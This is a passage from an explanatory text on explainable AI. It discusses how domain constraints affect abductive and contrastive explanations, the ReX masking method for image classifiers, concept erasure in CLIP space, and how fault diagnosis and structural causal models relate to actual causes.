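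A more serious objection is that the link between sufficient reasons and actual causes breaks once domain constraints exclude some inputs.

### What a constraint can hide

For the input (1, 1, 0), the constraint that x₁ implies x₂ shortens the explanation from {x₁, x₂} to {x₁}. Yet x₂ has responsibility 1, since flipping x₂ alone changes the network's output from "yes" to "no". The shorter explanation omits x₂ only because the constraint rules out the resulting input, (1, 0, 0).

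A constraint of the same form can not only remove a feature the network uses from an explanation but also add one it ignores. In the example from *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, the classifier uses only f₁, but "f₂ = 0" is a valid explanation because f₁ implies f₂, so f₁ must be 0 whenever f₂ is. The responsibility of f₂ is 0 because changing it never changes the prediction, whatever other features are changed.

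One could argue that an explanation should leave out x₂ when x₂ cannot change on its own. If x₁ means "is a husband" and x₂ means "is married", nobody can stop being married and remain a husband, so there is no point in telling a user about that change. Bertossi's framework can exclude such changes by declaring a feature exogenous. Interventions may not change an exogenous feature, so it can be neither an actual cause nor part of a contingency set. But this is cruder than a constraint, because making x₂ exogenous would also rule out changing x₁ and x₂ together, which is what happens when a husband gets divorced.

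The reply is right about which other possible people would get a different prediction, but it doesn't establish what caused the network's output. Someone deciding how to respond to a decision needs to know who would get a different prediction, and so does an analyst who wants to predict the network's outputs for valid records. A developer would also want to know that the network outputs "no" for (1, 0, 0), whether or not such a person can exist. If a clerk mistakenly records a husband as unmarried, the prediction changes.

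The reply is also weaker when the constraint comes from data rather than definitions, because the omitted change may then be possible, as in the income example.

The reply also doesn't justify citing f₂. When f₁ is 0, changing f₂ from 0 to 1 gives a possible input and leaves the classifier's answer the same. Cooper and Amgoud reject the explanation that cites f₂ because "f₁ = 0" covers more inputs, but the explanation that covers more inputs doesn't always cite the feature the classifier uses. Changing a feature and running the network again is a more direct way to find out whether the classifier uses it.

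### Changing parts of an image

LIME-Aleph swaps cells in an image and runs the network on the altered versions to find out which relations matter, but each swap changes several relations at once. If a green square sits on a blue one, swapping them reverses "on", "under", "top of" and "bottom of". A changed answer shows that the network depends on the arrangement, but not which of the four relations it depends on.

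Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, dispense with relations and look for a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the network's classification when a fixed masking value replaces all the others. Their program, ReX, needs only the network's outputs. It works in these steps:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and run the network on the combinations of visible and masked rectangles.
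2. Give each rectangle a responsibility score. If two rectangles are sufficient together but neither is sufficient alone, each scores 1/2.
3. Divide the important rectangles into four again and repeat, keeping any other rectangle they depend on visible. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four score the same.
4. Repeat the process from 20 random starting divisions and average the scores.
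5. Starting from a fully masked image, reveal the pixels in order of their scores until the network gives the original class.

The explanation is the set of pixels revealed in the last step. These pixels are sufficient for the prediction by construction, though a smaller set might also be enough. In a photograph of a bus with a person in front, one explanation was the rear tyre. A tyre doesn't make something a bus, so we learn something about the network from this explanation but little about buses.

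Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with up to eight other methods on three networks and four sets of images. Since the other methods only rank pixels, the researchers applied the last step of ReX to those rankings too. The table shows how much of an ImageNet photograph the explanation covers on average for four of the methods. Grad-CAM uses the network's internal gradients, and RISE masks random parts of the image.

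| Method | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |

ReX produced the smallest explanations in every test, in about 6 seconds per image. The comparison favours it somewhat, because ReX builds its ranking from the same kind of masking that the last step uses. A more independent test used photographs on which the researchers had placed black patches that didn't change the classification. For ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation lay outside the patches, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods. On one set of images with outlines drawn by people, however, Grad-CAM and LIME placed slightly more of their ResNet50 explanations inside the outlined objects than ReX did.

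These explanations are far smaller than the proved ones, which had to fix more than half the pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph, but they guarantee much less. A proof covers every value the other pixels can take within its limits, while ReX tests one masking value. Chockler and colleagues considered requiring the chosen pixels to be sufficient whatever values the others take, but expected this to give less intuitive results for images.

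They also prove that a ReX explanation corresponds to an actual cause, but not of the original prediction. The proof starts from a fully masked image, which the network assigns to a different class. In that image, the fact that the explanation's pixels are masked is an actual cause of the network not giving the original class. In the unmasked image, the network may not need those pixels to give the original class. For example, ReX found four separate explanations for one photograph of a starfish, so hiding one of them would probably not change the classification.

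Domain constraints are less of a problem for images than for census records. Chockler and colleagues argue that pixels are causally independent, because covering one part of an image doesn't change the rest. A photograph with an object in front of its subject is still a valid photograph. This argument is convincing for small patches, but an image with 97% of its pixels masked is much further from ordinary training data, so the doubt Srinivasan and colleagues had about altered molecules also applies to it.

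### Erasing concepts

A set of pixels has no name, so in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) intervene on named concepts instead. Their abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased from the network's activations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction.

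The method uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to find the concepts. Captions about harbours, for example, give a direction in this space that stands for "harbour". A linear map translates the activations of another network into CLIP's space. The program erases concepts in that space, translates the result back, and runs the last part of that network on it.

The researchers compared three ways to erase a concept. In the one they designed, the new activations are

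r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

Here z contains the original activations, and the columns of C are the concept directions. G is CᵀC, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that exists for every matrix. The list t holds each concept's target score, which is 0 for erased concepts and the original score for the rest.

Erasing one concept can weaken another, even when the second concept's score is held fixed. Suppose, in two dimensions, that "harbour" has the direction (1, 0), "boat" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the image's activations are also (0.6, 0.8). The scores are then 0.6 for "harbour" and 1 for "boat". Erasing "harbour" while keeping the score for "boat" changes the activations to (0, 1.25). Canizales and colleagues measure a concept's strength by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the activations, and for "boat" this falls from 1 to 0.8. They acknowledge that erasure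 can have such side effects in practice.

They also assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so a single run of the network is enough to test a set of concepts. Without this assumption, the program would have to test every combination of the remaining concepts.

The tests used CLIP itself and two kinds of image network, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for the prediction on some ship photographs, and "forest" alone on some deer photographs. If the erasure worked as intended, these concepts explain the network's predictions, but they are a poor guide to what makes something a ship or a deer, because a ship out at sea is still a ship. This mismatch is the useful part of the result for someone looking for faults in the network.

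For most groups of images, such as all correctly classified photographs of one class, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. But the number of explanations depended heavily on the erasure method. For cars that one network classified correctly, the same search algorithm found an average of 1,602 contrastive explanations per image with the researchers' own method, 167 with a second and 56 with a third. The researchers dropped the third method for the VGG19 networks because it often changed the prediction before it had erased anything, and so couldn't show what a concept contributed.

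Some explanations are hard to believe, such as "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", which is one of the most common for ships. Canizales and colleagues take irrelevant concepts as signs that a network relies on spurious cues. The direction labelled "sausage" may affect the prediction, but it might represent something else in photographs of ships, such as a long, rounded shape. Canizales and colleagues also suggest that the larger number of irrelevant concepts for VGG19 may come from the map into CLIP's space rather than from the network.

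### Faulty circuits

Engineers have long searched for causes by logical means when they diagnose faults. Bertossi shows that one standard method, consistency-based diagnosis, finds actual causes. In an example with two gates, A outputs 1 if inputs a and b are both 1, and O outputs 1 if A's output or a third input, c, is 1. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the circuit should output 1, but it outputs 0. The model of the circuit describes only how working gates behave:

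A is not faulty → (x ↔ a ∧ b)

O is not faulty → (d ↔ x ∨ c)

where x is A's output and d is the circuit's. If neither gate is faulty, these statements contradict the observed output. A diagnosis is a set of gates that removes the contradiction when one assumes they are faulty. Assuming that O is faulty is enough. Assuming that only A is faulty is not, because c alone should have made O output 1.

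If we treat "faulty" as a feature that can change, the question becomes which components are actual causes. O has responsibility 1 and A has responsibility 0. In models of this kind, a component is an actual cause with a minimal contingency set Γ exactly when the component and Γ together form a minimal diagnosis.

Bertossi also applies diagnosis to classifiers. One pretends the opposite output was correct, assumes the classifier works, and looks for "faulty" inputs that would explain the difference. For the three-input network and (1, 1, 0), the minimal diagnoses are {x₁} and {x₂}, the same as the contrastive explanations.

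Diagnoses match causes less closely for classifiers than for the circuit. In the circuit, adding more faulty gates to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis, because the model doesn't restrict what faulty gates do. In a classifier, changing more features can undo the effect of the first change. For (1, 1, 1), changing x₂ gives a "no", but changing x₁ as well gives (0, 0, 1), which is a "yes" again. Bertossi presents the connection between diagnoses and causes mainly through small examples and calls it a beginning. An earlier version for database queries led to new algorithms and complexity results, so diagnosis programs might eventually help find the causes of a network's predictions too.

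### Rain and wet roads

Bertossi points out that a purely logical model doesn't distinguish causes from effects. For example, Cooper and Amgoud's constraint "if it rains, then the road is certainly wet" is logically equivalent to "if the road is dry, it isn't raining". Both versions rule out rain on a dry road, but neither specifies that rain makes the road wet or that drying the road wouldn't stop the rain.

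Suppose two networks predict the risk of an accident from whether it is raining and whether the road is wet. One network's output depends only on the rain, and the other's only on the road. Under the constraint, each network has a valid explanation that cites the feature that the network does not use.

| Network depends on | Case and prediction | Valid explanation citing the other feature | Effect of changing that feature in the world |
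|---|---|---|---|
| rain | no rain, dry road: low risk | "the road is dry" | wetting the road doesn't bring rain, so the prediction stays the same |
| road | rain, wet road: high risk | "it is raining" | without the rain the road would be dry, so the prediction changes |

The two explanations are alike logically, and both fail the coverage requirement because "no rain" and "wet road" cover more cases. But rain is a cause of the second network's prediction, because it makes the road wet, while the dry road is not a cause of the first network's prediction.

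A structural causal model can tell them apart. It has an equation for each variable that depends on others, and each equation works in only one direction. Here the equation would be

wet := rain or hose

which says that the road is wet if it rains or someone hoses it down. To represent an intervention, one replaces the equation for the variable in question with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Putting a cover over the road sets "wet" to false while the rain continues, a combination that the constraint rules out. Stopping the rain leaves the equation in place, so the road is dry unless someone uses the hose.

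To answer the question about the world, the model would also need an equation for accidents, which has to come from knowledge of roads and drivers, not from either network. If wet roads cause accidents, "the road is dry" is a good explanation of the low accident risk, even though it isn't why the first network predicted a low risk.

A causal model would also show which constraints still hold after an intervention. "Every husband is married" always will, because it follows from what the words mean, but the constraint about rain fails if someone covers the road. Yu and colleagues mined thousands of constraints from data, but these reflect only which combinations occurred, so an expert would have to work out which ones describe causes and which way the causation runs.
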